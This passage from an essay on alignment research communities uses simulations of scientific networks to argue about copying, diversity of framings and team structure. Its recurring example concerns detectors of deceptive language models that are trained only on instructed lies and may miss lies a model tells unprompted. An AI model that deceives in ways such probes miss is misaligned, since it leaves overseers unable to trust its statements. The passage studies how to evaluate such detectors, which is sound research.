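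Alignment research is a small field that often lacks good data, so it might meet these conditions, but nobody knows how well the model describes it. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that withholding good data is a strange way to deal with a shortage of it. A community could instead share everything and have some people keep testing the less popular method, or require more evidence before anyone abandons it. They consider the finding that communities need a period of varied beliefs more robust than the finding that communicating less helps.

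### Copying what looks successful

The researchers in Zollman's model can count their successes correctly. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates communities that can't, which makes it more relevant to a problem swap. Each simulated scientist collects data and builds a theory, represented by a small neural network, then copies parts of other scientists' theories. The scientists can see how well a theory fits the data they have collected, but not how well it fits the rest of the simulated world.

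In 2,301 simulations, the scientists consistently overestimated their theories, even when they didn't copy each other. The overestimate was larger when they strongly preferred to copy theories that looked successful. This preference raised the quality of the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36) but lowered that of the best quarter (−0.57), with almost no effect on the average. It also made the predictions of scientists studying the same thing more similar.

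Louis and Dubova then had a search program adjust the scientists' habits to make their theories look as successful as possible. In all six environments they tried, the program favoured strong copying of apparent success and the most complex theories allowed. Complex theories can fit noise in the data, so they look better than they are.

Builders of deception detectors could behave similarly. If their data consist of lies that models were instructed to tell, and everyone copies the probe with the highest score, the field's weakest probes will improve but there will be fewer unusual ones, including any that might have worked on lies models tell without instruction. The simulation isolates the effect of copying, so it can't show how strong this tendency is among real researchers, who also care about reputation and may distrust a score that looks too good.

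### Refine and PIBBSS

Some programmes have tried to widen alignment research by bringing in new people. In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month incubator in which people with unusual ideas about alignment were to develop their own research directions. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, later described the results as mixed and rather different from what the programme had aimed for, and Conjecture planned no second round. The PIBBSS fellowship instead pairs newcomers with mentors who already work on alignment.

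People who develop their own directions may never produce anything that others can use, while PIBBSS fellows may adopt their mentors' framing. Counting papers, or fellows who stay in the field, would not show whether a fellow brought a new framing or gave up their own. A programme could check this by asking fellows and mentors, at the start and again at the end, to write down what they think the problem is and what would count as progress. If the fellows' answers had moved towards the mentors' and the mentors' had not moved towards the fellows', the programme would have brought in more people but no new framing.

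### One mixed team or several separate ones

People with different framings can work in the same team or in separate teams. In a mixed team, someone can question a label before the others have built a dataset around it. But the team may spend a long time on misunderstandings, or settle on a single framing anyway, as the researchers in Ostrowski's grant workshop seem to have done within an hour. Separate teams can each develop their framing without defending it at every meeting, but they may ignore each other.

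Experiments on how closely group members should communicate have produced conflicting results. Wu and O'Connor describe one by Derex and Boyd, in which groups of six developed technologies by building on earlier steps. When all six members could see every innovation, they failed to discover the most advanced technologies. Groups with fewer links between members were much more likely to discover them, because small teams explored different paths and then combined what they found. But Mason and Watts found that people solving problems generally did worse with fewer links.

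What separate teams tell each other may matter as much as how often they talk. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated a dispute between two theories of burning. In the older theory, burning things lose mass by releasing a substance called phlogiston, while in the newer one they gain mass by combining with oxygen. In the simulated world, burning things gained mass. Eight agents measured the change in mass, and another eight measured how much gas the burning material took up.

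When the agents shared only what they thought each theory predicted, those measuring mass favoured oxygen and those measuring gas favoured phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Research teams could similarly exchange accuracy figures for years without learning that they disagree about what the figures mean. They would do better to also share their framings and their reasons for preferring them.

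Sharing preferences could also spread a mistake if the more confident team is wrong. All of Hallgren and colleagues' agents knew both theories from the start, but teams in a real field may not. If every team counts instructed lies as deception, for example, they have no second framing to share until someone thinks of one.

Suppose somebody has, and four of the 40 researchers who build deception detectors question the usual label. If the four join different teams of four, and each has a 30% chance of persuading their team, 1.2 teams on average will avoid the swap. If they form their own team, only that team will avoid it. The numbers are about the same, but the team of four can also build a dataset of lies that no prompt asked for, which a lone objector may not manage. The other nine teams could then test their own probes on it. A poor score would be harder to dismiss than a colleague's opinion,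 although somebody would still have to get those teams to run the test.

Wu and O'Connor consider several ways to keep different approaches alive, including more stubborn scientists and less communication, and reject many of them as impractical or unethical. They are more hopeful about funders coordinating which topics people work on. A funder could support two teams with different definitions of deception, let them work separately for a year, and make the final payment depend on each team testing its detector on the other's data. This would cost more than funding one team, and one definition may just be worse. Wu and O'Connor warn that a community can also waste effort by keeping poor approaches going for too long, so the funder would need to decide in advance which results would end its support for either team.
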